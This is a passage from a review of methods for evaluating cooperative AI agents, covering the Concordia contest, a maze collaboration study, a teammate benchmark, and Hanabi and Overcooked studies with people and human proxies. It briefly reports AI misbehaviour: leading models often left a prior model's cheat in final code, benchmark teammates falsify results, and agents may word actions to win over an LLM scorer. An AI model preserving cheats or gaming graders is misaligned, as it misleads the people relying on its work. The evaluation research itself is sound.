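In the Concordia contest, held in 2024, 25 teams submitted final agents for negotiations and group dilemmas conducted in ordinary language. Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025. A language model called the game master tells each character what is happening, reads what the characters try to do and decides what follows. A scoring system that also uses a language model then turns the outcome into points. The contest had five kinds of scenario:

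| Scenario | The dilemma |
|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labour dispute | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning |
| Pub visit | Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side |
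| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

Teams submitted only a scaffold, the code around the model, which might store memories or do arithmetic. Every scaffold ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, with a limit on how often it could call the model. This kept teams with more money from buying a better model. But it also made a match between two submissions an easier test than a match between models from different developers.

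During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored in public scenarios. The final test used 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place and number of players but kept the same five dilemmas. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest result possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one doesn't depend on which agents took part. The mean score was 0.426, but a very low minimum can inflate such scores, as it did in Coins. A comparison with a simple agent is therefore easier to interpret. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 submissions did better than the organisers' best baseline. After allowing for chance and for differences between scenarios, Smith and colleagues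 found that only five were clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The final test may also have been harder, since some of its co-players were designed to be uncooperative. Running an unchanged baseline in both sets of scenarios would help separate these explanations. If the baseline's score fell as far as the submissions' scores, the harder final test would be the more likely cause.

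The organisers labelled each kind of scenario with the skills it required. Smith and colleagues found that agents struggled in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Five kinds of scenario are too few to separate the effects of these skills. In the published list of labels, persuasion applies to every kind of scenario except haggling, following conventions only to the reality show, and coordination only to the pub visit. Anything else that made the reality show difficult would therefore look like a weakness in following conventions.

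All these scores come from Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old model that sometimes produced irrelevant text or lost track of its goal. The mean of 0.426 is therefore poor evidence of how well current models cooperate.

### Does a high return show cooperation?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, an announcement for entrants, kept the 2023 contest's definition of cooperative intelligence and its ranking of teams by average individual returns. To connect returns to that definition, the organisers relied on "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent can do well only through mutual gains. Smith and colleagues' general protocol instead scores an agent by the share of players who adopt cooperative strategies.

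A simplified labour dispute with invented numbers shows when this substitution works. Each of five workers either strikes, which raises everybody's pay by 1 point, or stays at work, which earns that worker 2 points that day. The bots always strike.

| Policy of the agents under test | Own return, one agent with four bots | Own return, four agents with one bot |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 5 | 5 |
| Keep working | 6 | 3 |

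The workers' collective return is 25 when all of them strike, 22 when one agent keeps working, and 13 when four do. When copies of the agent are in the majority, free riding lowers their own returns, so scoring agents by their own return ranks the striker first. A lone agent earns more by continuing to work while the bots strike. With both cases weighted equally, the striker scores 5 and the free rider 4.5, but the free rider scores higher if lone agents make up more than two-thirds of the test.

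The contest's design allows such exceptions. Some of its bots were naive altruists, and haggling can reward the hardest bargainer. Smith and colleagues say only that defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own return, so individual return was partial evidence of cooperation.

Using a model to assign the points adds another source of error. An agent might score well because it describes its actions in a way that the game master or the scoring model tends to accept. Rescoring the same transcripts with a different model would reveal some of these cases.

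### Solving a maze alone and together

A low score in Concordia can reflect poor cooperation or a model too weak to follow the game. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by giving models a 6×6 maze, drawn in text symbols, to solve alone and in pairs. Each agent in a pair gets a copy with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents can talk for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move, but nobody tells them how to refer to the squares.

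Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions, with 100 attempts in each:

- one model with the complete maze;
- one model with both partial copies;
- two copies of the model, each with one partial copy.

A drop between the first two conditions comes from having to combine the information. A further drop in the third comes from having to work with another agent. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, the score is

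$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

Agents that stop 2 steps short of the end of an 8-step route score 0.75, and agents that finish farther from the end than they started get a negative score.

About half the models solved the complete maze almost perfectly. Splitting the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third, and almost all models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The prompt didn't specify an order for coordinates, and in one failure a Grok 3 agent gave each square's row first while its partner, also Grok 3, gave the column first. The mismatch wasn't obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way.

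The comparison between solo agents and pairs is inexact because a solo agent proposes a whole route and gets a chance to revise it, while a pair must agree on one step at a time. To mark the pairs, a language model extracts the agreed route from each conversation, and a program checks it under many possible coordinate systems. Other models gave similar results as graders, but some agents lost points because of marking errors. The program couldn't interpret the routes when copies of Claude Sonnet 4 split up to explore separately, and GPT-5's few failures in the 6×6 maze were also marking errors.

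Davidson and colleagues then paired different models, with at least 50 conversations per pairing. The pairing of OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Evaluators should therefore test each pair in both orders, for the same reason that they swap seats in cross-play.

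The ranking of partners also depended on who made them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was stronger than Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with other models than with a copy of itself. A model's score with copies of itself is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on its score with unfamiliar partners.

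A single opening message from o3 raised the scores of weaker models that then finished the maze without o3. Supplying a coordinate system in the prompt would probably have the same effect, but it would remove much of what the test is meant to measure.

How a partner appears in the prompt can also matter. Most AI services label every message as coming from either the user or the model, and have no label for another agent. If the partner's messages look like a user's, the model may agree too readily, because developers train models to be helpful to users. Davidson and colleagues told each model that the user was relaying messages from another agent, and marked those messages.

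The tested models are from 2025. GPT-5 lost little even in 10×10 mazes, so the original maze is probably too easy to show differences between the strongest current models.

### Teammates who cause a problem

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, extend the solo comparison to more realistic work. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, published in November 2026, has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. Each model attempts a task in three versions:

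1. Alone, with all the facts.
2. In a team where a scripted teammate behaves well. This is the baseline.
3. In a team where the scripted teammate causes a problem. This is the test, and it runs three times.

The model's score is its average test result on the tasks it passed alone, with equal weight for each of eight dimensions of teamwork.

The scripted teammate uses the same prewritten lines with every tested model, like an actor in a psychology experiment who treats every participant the same way. Two judge models label the tested model's reply, for example as complying or objecting, and the label determines the teammate's next line. If the two judges disagree, a third decides. The other teammates are live language models, and a program checks the final result.

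Wu and colleagues tested 18 models. The last column below gives the average for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Dimension | Problem in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that it holds the deciding fact | 88 |
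| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate is absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has cheated or left a false record | 81 |
| Taking initiative | Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73 |
| Emotional intelligence | An upset teammate withdraws with a key fact | 45 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands its own split and threatens to leave | 16 |

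The next table compares those five models with the best and worst open-weight models. All ran with light reasoning settings.

| Model | Tasks passed alone | Baseline | Test | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 236 | 96.8 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
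| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2. The 80 held-out tasks gave nearly the same ranking as the 160 public ones, and scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. So there is no sign yet that developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The comparison will be more useful once they have had time to do so.

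The baseline helps locate the failures. On tasks they could do alone, the five leading models lost about 3 points when working in a calm team and another 25 when the teammate caused a problem. In some failures, the model didn't notice that help was needed. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 read a notice of a price rise four times and protected its own orders, but never checked the queue where an absent colleague's order was waiting. In other cases, models saw the problem and left it. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding tasks that they took over from a model that had cheated, and in 44 of those the final code still contained the cheat.

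### What the solo test removes

Without the solo test, a model that can't write the required program would look like a bad teammate. Scoring only the tasks a model passes alone removes most of these cases, but some remain because each model takes the solo test only once. A model that can do a task 60% of the time has a 60% chance of qualifying, and would then fail about 40% of the test runs even if it were a perfect teammate. Requiring three solo passes would cut its chance of qualifying to 22%.

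The solo test also creates a selection effect. Suppose two models are equally good teammates, each passing 80% of team tests on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The model that can do every task alone scores 60%, while the one that can do only the easy tasks alone scores 80% because its hard tasks don't count.

Wu and colleagues found a weak effect of this kind. Tasks that more models failed alone also tended to be harder in a team, most clearly when the model had to take over somebody else's work. They used a statistical model to estimate how each AI model would have done on its missing tasks. Weaker models lost up to 3.9 points, and no model moved by more than one rank. They also compared each pair of entries on only the tasks both had passed alone, counting a model's high-reasoning runs as a separate entry. The higher-ranked entry won 271 of 276 comparisons.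 The overall ranking is therefore fairly robust to this effect, but scores for single dimensions are less so. When a model had qualified for only 10 to 19 tasks in a dimension, its score in that dimension moved by 6.8 points on average.

By design, the solo test excludes tasks that a model can't solve alone, and neither correction makes up for this. In many real teams, people work together because no member can do the whole job. A model that can't solve a problem but knows which colleague to ask gets no credit here. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks measure the losses from working in a team but not the benefits.

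The solo test also does not make the score independent of general ability. Across 17 of the models, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with a public index of ability. Capable models may be better teammates, or a single solo attempt may not screen out all differences in ability. Some models of similar ability still score very differently. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the index, but Gemini scores 11 points higher as a teammate.

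### Scripted partners and built-in answers

A scripted teammate puts every model under the same pressure, which makes the comparison fair. The results apply to real colleagues only if they would react in roughly the same way as the scripted one. The script also depends on the judges' labels. The judges agreed on 81% of messages overall, but on only 68% in the tests of emotional intelligence. When people labelled 40 messages, they disagreed with the judges' final label on seven. In two of those cases, the judges' label had made the teammate give way, and the model then passed.

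The live teammates, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B, are also stand-ins for unfamiliar partners. Davidson and colleagues' mixed pairs show that a model can do unusually well or badly with a particular model family. Repeating some tasks with other live teammates would show whether the ranking depends on these three.

All these tests also rely on the scenario's author knowing which behaviour is cooperative. The conflict tasks show how much this can affect a score. A model scores 1 for reaching the split with the highest combined value for the two sides, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in. In one task about dividing camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 first proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but scored 0 because it accepted its partner's 37-point offer when the partner threatened to leave.

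Across all 18 models, deals made after giving in were worth 93% of the possible total on average. Models that held firm reached a deal only 76% of the time, and those deals were worth 90%. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest conflict score, 53, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest, 8. But if a missed deal counts as zero, Nemotron achieved about 75% of the possible joint points and Opus about 93%. Wu and colleagues keep the conflict score because they want to know whether a model gives in to pressure. A developer who cares about the joint return should use the points instead, which reverses the ranking of these two models.

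The scenario's author also decides who belongs to the group. In Concordia's labour dispute, striking counts as cooperation because it helps the other workers. The boss is a character too, and a score that included the boss's losses could favour a different agent.

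## Testing agents with people and with models of people

Scripts and other agents are only substitutes when an agent's eventual partners will be people. Testing the agent directly with people gives two results, the team's score and the person's opinion of the agent, which can conflict. It is also slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly, so many evaluators train models that imitate people and test agents with those instead.

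### Running a study with people

A careful study has seven steps:

1. Recruit people who resemble the agent's future users.
2. Teach them the game, check that they understand it, and let them practise.
3. Hide each agent's identity, for example by telling agents apart only by the colour of their hats.
4. Randomise or balance the order in which people meet the agents, because players improve with practice and later tire.
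5. Use agents from several training runs of each method.
6. Record the team's score in every episode. If luck matters, give each agent the same decks or starting positions.
7. Ask for ratings, or for a choice between agents, before revealing what the partner was.

Some of the studies below tested only one trained agent per method, which limits what they can establish about the method itself. Suppose the average scores of a method's training runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and single games with the same agent have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{game}}$. With $R$ runs and $n$ independent games spread evenly over them, the standard error of the method's average score is

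$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{n}}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 2 points and $\sigma_{\text{game}}$ is 5, a hundred games with one agent give a standard error of 2.06 points, and more games with that agent cannot bring it below 2. Spreading the hundred games over five agents reduces the standard error to 1.02. A developer who only wants to choose between two finished agents can ignore the variation between runs.

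Any score from play with recruited people assumes that they resemble later users and that a short session predicts longer use. A one-minute session can't show whether a person would have learned the agent's habits in an hour. The developer also has to decide whether the goal is points or an agent that people like.

### Twenty people and two Hanabi bots

Hu and colleagues ran a small study in 2020 to test whether other-play, their method for training agents to cooperate with strangers, also helps agents cooperate with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with a bot trained by other-play and one with the leading self-play bot, and knew nothing about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, so neither bot could benefit from easier cards and nobody saw the same deck twice. The researchers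 also alternated which bot came first.

Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play bot, and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 85%. The other-play bot had the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If the bots were equally good, the chance of the other-play bot winning at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons would be about 0.004.

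These averages include the points teams had scored before losing all their lives. The official rules score those games as zero, but applying that rule would not change the ranking. Only three games with the self-play bot ended with lives left, so its average under the official rules could be at most 3.75. The other-play bot's average would be at least 4.95, even if each of its nine lost games had reached 24 points before the last life was lost.

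The self-play bot's failure with people was hard to predict from cross-play, where it had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. That was almost 12 points more than it scored with people. Part of the drop probably comes from the people's own mistakes. The other-play bot's method had also scored far higher in cross-play than the bot did with people. The 6.6-point difference between the two bots is better evidence of how well each suits human partners, because both played with comparable people and identical decks.

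However, the study compares two bots, not two training methods. Hu and colleagues picked each bot for its high cross-play score, and the bots came from separate training efforts that may have differed in more than their use of other-play.

### Points and preferences in Hanabi

In a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, people didn't necessarily prefer the agent they scored higher with. The study left open whether people could come to prefer a trained agent to a hand-written one.

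A much larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 participants and eight agents. Five agents were trained and three were hand-written, including one that moved at random. After a comprehension test, each person played four games with one agent and four with another, in random order. The first game with each was practice. Participants knew the agents only as the first and second bot, and they earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games they rated statements about the bot, such as whether it was predictable, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating.

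The table gives the correlation between this rating and several measures of the agents. All the measures except the score with people come from games between agents.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the participants | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with the same method (trained agents only) | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
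| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The random agent does badly on almost any measure, so including it makes almost any measure appear to predict people's ratings. Without it, the team's own score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings ($0.20^2$), and cross-play with other methods has no detectable relationship with ratings. The agents trained with other-play and Any-Play had the highest scores with other methods, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. Three agents trained by off-belief learning scored only 12.5 to 14.8 with other methods but received some of the highest ratings. People preferred these trained agents to the hand-written ones, which answers the question left from 2021.

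The finding is strongest as evidence that a higher inter-algorithm score doesn't guarantee a higher teamwork rating. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because the hundreds of ratings could be compared with only seven cross-play scores, one for each agent other than the random agent.

People seemed to react strongly to moves that looked plainly wrong. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card play, 43% were for cards the agent should have known it couldn't play, though such plays made up at most about 1% of moves when agents played each other. The researchers estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points, on a scale that runs to 35. But no agent except the random one did this in more than 0.5% of its moves,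 so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

### When people can steer their partner

People may also like an agent because they can control it. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent with extra rewards for loading onions, plating soup and delivering it. The size of each reward changed at random from episode to episode, and the agent could see the current values. A person can later set these values to encourage or discourage each job.

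In their first experiment, 59 people compared the agent with an ordinary self-play agent in 45-second rounds, with the controls hidden and set to neutral. The new agent's teams delivered more soups in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one of the cooks can do the jobs that the controls affect.

The second experiment used only the new agent, with 116 people and three conditions. Participants set the controls themselves, saw settings that the researchers had drawn at random, or saw no settings. After each round they rated the agent on a 21-step scale. After controlling for score, people who set the controls rated the agent 1.39 steps more enjoyable than people who saw no settings, a slightly larger effect than the 1.23-step increase from one extra soup.

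Seeing the agent's settings made it more predictable to people, and choosing them made it no more so. But people who chose the settings found the agent more enjoyable and more effective than did people who could only see them. An evaluator who asked only about predictability would have missed these benefits of choosing.

Participants could also choose a partner for a final round in each kitchen, and they usually chose the controllable one. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people put predictability ahead of points. The evidence is weak because each person had tried the controls in only three rounds per kitchen, so they could hardly know which of the nine possible combinations scored best.

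Scores and participants' opinions agreed again in a late-2026 Overcooked study by Zhang and colleagues. They trained a pool of agents in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cooperate with that pool while also predicting what would happen next. Seventy-three online recruits played 200 timesteps with this agent and with each of five others, in random order, in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. The new agent earned the highest average return in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the others had. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less obstructive than the others.

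One explanation fits all these results. When one agent is much more capable than another, people notice and like it better, so their opinions agree with the scores. When the agents are closer in ability, people's preferences depend on other qualities. The Hanabi results are consistent with this, since the correlation between score and rating was weaker when the researchers left out the random agent.

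### Who passes the onions

A good team score doesn't show whether the agent helped, because a capable person can make up for a useless partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measure how much the two players use each other's work. They describe each action $a$ by the facts that must be true beforehand, $\text{pre}(a)$, and the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. An action by player $j$ at time $t$ and a later action by player $i$ form an interdependent pair if

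$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}).$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up. The second cook can do this only because the first put the onion there.

Biswas and colleagues call a pair constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal, as when an onion goes into a finished soup, and the players aren't passing it in circles. The second condition means that the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before.

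One study recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by four methods: COLE, Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), fictitious co-play, and Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), a version of fictitious co-play that rewards variety among training partners. Either cook can make soup alone in the Counter Circuit layout, but neither can in Forced Coordination.

| Method | Return, Counter Circuit | Constructive pairs | Return, Forced Coordination | Constructive pairs |
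|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

In Counter Circuit, teams with COLE delivered almost four soups, which takes more than 11 onions, but made fewer than two constructive handovers. They therefore worked mostly individually, although passing onions is faster in that layout. MEP ranked second on return but last on constructive pairs.

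Biswas and colleagues also point out that return and interdependence rise together in Forced Coordination. This follows almost directly from the scoring, because each 20-point soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter. Every handover should therefore correspond to 5 points, as it does in all four rows, so the interdependence measure adds almost no information beyond the score in that kitchen.

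The analysis can also show who tried to cooperate. When people made something available to the agents in Counter Circuit, the agents failed to use it 70% to 98% of the time, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Some of these actions may not have been offers, since a person may put an onion down just to free their hands. A scripted partner removes this doubt. When Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a cook that only put onions on the Counter Circuit counter, the agents ignored at least three-quarters of its offers, and HSP and fictitious co-play delivered no soup.

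Counting constructive pairs is more useful for explaining a score than for replacing it. An agent could raise the count by leaving every onion on the counter for its partner to carry the last step. The count also doesn't include moving out of a partner's way.

### Checking a questionnaire

Researchers often write their own questions for a study, which makes ratings hard to compare between studies. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two general questionnaires, each with a version for human partners:

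- The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's behaviour in a single task, such as whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve.
- The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own support for it and the partner's contribution.

Answers to the questionnaires range from 1 to 6. Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaires with 409 people in three settings: Hanabi, fact-checking with a chatbot, and planning electric car trips. They used only the cooperativity scale for the trip planner because they considered the planner a tool with too little agency to count as a teammate.

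They first checked whether answers to the statements rise and fall together, as they should if the statements measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If $k$ statements vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, then

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The cooperativity scale averaged 0.93, or a correlation of about 0.49 between statements. In Hanabi, the part of the teaming scale about the person's own support reached only 0.37 to 0.50, or correlations of about 0.16 to 0.25, so an evaluator should not report it separately for a Hanabi study.

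A questionnaire should also distinguish good partners from bad ones. In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent trained only with the rule-based one. The partners' average cooperativity ratings were 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4, respectively, which was the order the researchers had expected.

Attig and colleagues told participants whether each partner was human or artificial after the games but before the ratings. Human partners' 0.4-point lead over the rule-based agent may therefore partly reflect the label. The label can't explain the 1.3-point gap between the two agents, because both were labelled artificial.

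Cooperativity ratings also had an average correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the partner's competence. People who find an agent capable tend to call it cooperative, so a high cooperativity rating isn't separate evidence of good teamwork. Reporting the rating beside the team's score makes it easier to see when the two diverge.

### Models of people

A human proxy is an agent trained on records of human play that stands in for a person. It can play thousands of games overnight, and every developer can test with the same one. Carroll and colleagues used such proxies for Overcooked in 2019, and they are now common test partners in that game.

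The simplest way to make a proxy is behavioural cloning. The designer trains a network to predict each move in the records from what the player had seen up to that point. The clone then plays the move with the highest predicted probability, or samples one from the predicted probabilities.

Clones often fail because small errors lead them into positions that the records don't cover. Suppose two clones play Hanabi together and each move has a 2% chance of being one that no person would make. The games in one published set last about 65 moves on average, so the chance of finishing without such a move is $0.98^{65}$, or about 27%. After the first such move, the clones have few examples to imitate. The 1,858 two-player games in that set include no score below 13, so a clone trained on them can't learn much about how people recover when a game goes badly wrong.

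The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* is a public test that pairs developers' agents with proxies for human Hanabi players. Its organisers trained clones to imitate human play, using almost 148,000 games from the website hanab.live. Three-player teams of these clones still lost all their lives in about 71% of games.

The organisers therefore gave the clones more training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training minimises

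$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual training loss, which pushes the agent towards a higher score. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and it is large when the proxy gives low probability to moves that the clone often makes. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. If $\lambda$ is too small, the proxy can develop private conventions, and if it is too large, the proxy remains as fragile as the clone.

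Three-player teams of the resulting proxies lost all their lives in only 0.27% of games. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice still matched a person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' rate. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people do.

These checks show that the proxies resemble the records, but not that an agent that does well with a proxy will do well with a person. The organisers describe games between people and proxies as the ultimate validation still to come. The records come from online players who share a set of written conventions and average about 23 points in the published games. They are probably poor stand-ins for casual players like the board game club members in Hu and colleagues' study.

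### A test that developers can't rehearse

The challenge's organisers keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train agents with them. Developers receive 3,079 games to learn from. They register their experiment in advance and get a key for a single run of 1,000 games, so they can't submit many versions and report only the luckiest.

The table shows the organisers' first results, from 2025. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

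| Method | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone with further training, like the proxies | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
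| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

In two-player games, off-belief learning used no human data and came within two points of the human proxies' own score. It came last of nine when Lucas and Allen paired agents with partners trained by other methods, so a developer's decision to use or reject it would depend on which set of partners they tested with. Participants in the 241-person study also rated off-belief agents highly, which suggests that the proxies were the better guide to human partners in this case.

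Other-play's mean score is five points below its median, probably because it usually did well but lost all its lives in a substantial share of games. A developer who wants to avoid such failures needs to see both the mean and the median, or the share of games that end with a score of zero.

In the second part of the challenge, agents predict people's moves in unseen games. The clone made the best predictions of any method limited to the public games, but had the lowest score with the proxies. The best response to a clone made very poor predictions but had the second-highest two-player score. Imitating people and cooperating with them are therefore different skills, so prediction accuracy is a poor substitute for a score with partners.

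DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting and had no special training for Hanabi, so its results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Do the substitutes rank agents as people do?

A substitute for people is useful for choosing an agent if it ranks agents in the same order as people do, even if its scores differ from theirs. Wang and colleagues tested this for the partners built by ZSC-Eval, their toolkit for creating partners with varied preferences. They recruited 152 people, of whom 145 gave valid data. Each person played about a minute with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The order was random, and hat colours concealed which agent was which.

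The published comparison covers five of the seven methods. It uses Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, then for $n$ methods

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The ranks for Counter Circuit were:

| Test partners | HSP | Fictitious co-play | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
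|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's partners and the human proxies tied at 0.90, and self-play agents reached 0.70. ZSC-Eval's advantage over the proxies therefore comes from one kitchen. The proxies were plain clones, so the comparison doesn't show how well proxies with further training, like those in the Hanabi challenge, would have done.

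Five methods are very few for a rank correlation, and one of them, self-play, was easy to place because it came last with every kind of partner. Without it, the three correlations in Counter Circuit become 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80. ZSC-Eval's perfect agreement on the other four methods is encouraging, but two random rankings of four methods would match one time in 24. Ranks also don't show how close the scores were, so a small change in the scores could swap two adjacent methods.

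The human ranking may not be stable either. Biswas and colleagues tested the same four methods with people in the same kitchen. By return, their order was COLE, MEP, HSP and fictitious co-play, while people in Wang and colleagues' study put HSP first, followed by fictitious co-play, MEP and COLE. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.80. The groups may have used different trained versions of each method, and their recruits may have played differently. Testing both sets of agents with the same recruits would help separate these explanations. Until then, agreement with a single human study is weak evidence that a substitute ranks agents as people would.

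## Combining many scores into one ranking

A test with many partners or scenarios produces a table with a row for each agent and a column for each partner or scenario. To rank the agents, the evaluator needs a rule for combining each row, and two reasonable rules can give opposite orders. Suppose agents A and B play three scenarios, and each score is the return that the agent and its partner share:

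| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A has the higher score in two of the three scenarios, but B's mean is 16.7 and A's is 7.3.

### Averages and worst cases

If agent $i$ scores $x_{ik}$ in scenario $k$, its weighted mean is $\sum_k w_k x_{ik}$, where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Using equal weights assumes that the agent will meet the scenarios in the same proportions in use as in the test set. Here B leads unless scenario 3 makes up less than 1/31 (about 3%) of the scenarios the agent meets in use. The mean also assumes that a point is worth the same in every scenario, so evaluators often normalise scores first, for example by the best response's return.

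The worst-case rule ranks agents by their lowest score, $\min_k x_{ik}$, and puts B ahead by 10 to 0. This makes sense if a single failure would be unacceptable. But one idle partner can make every agent's minimum zero, and adding partners can lower the minimum but never raise it. Ranking by the mean of each agent's lowest quarter of scores is less fragile.

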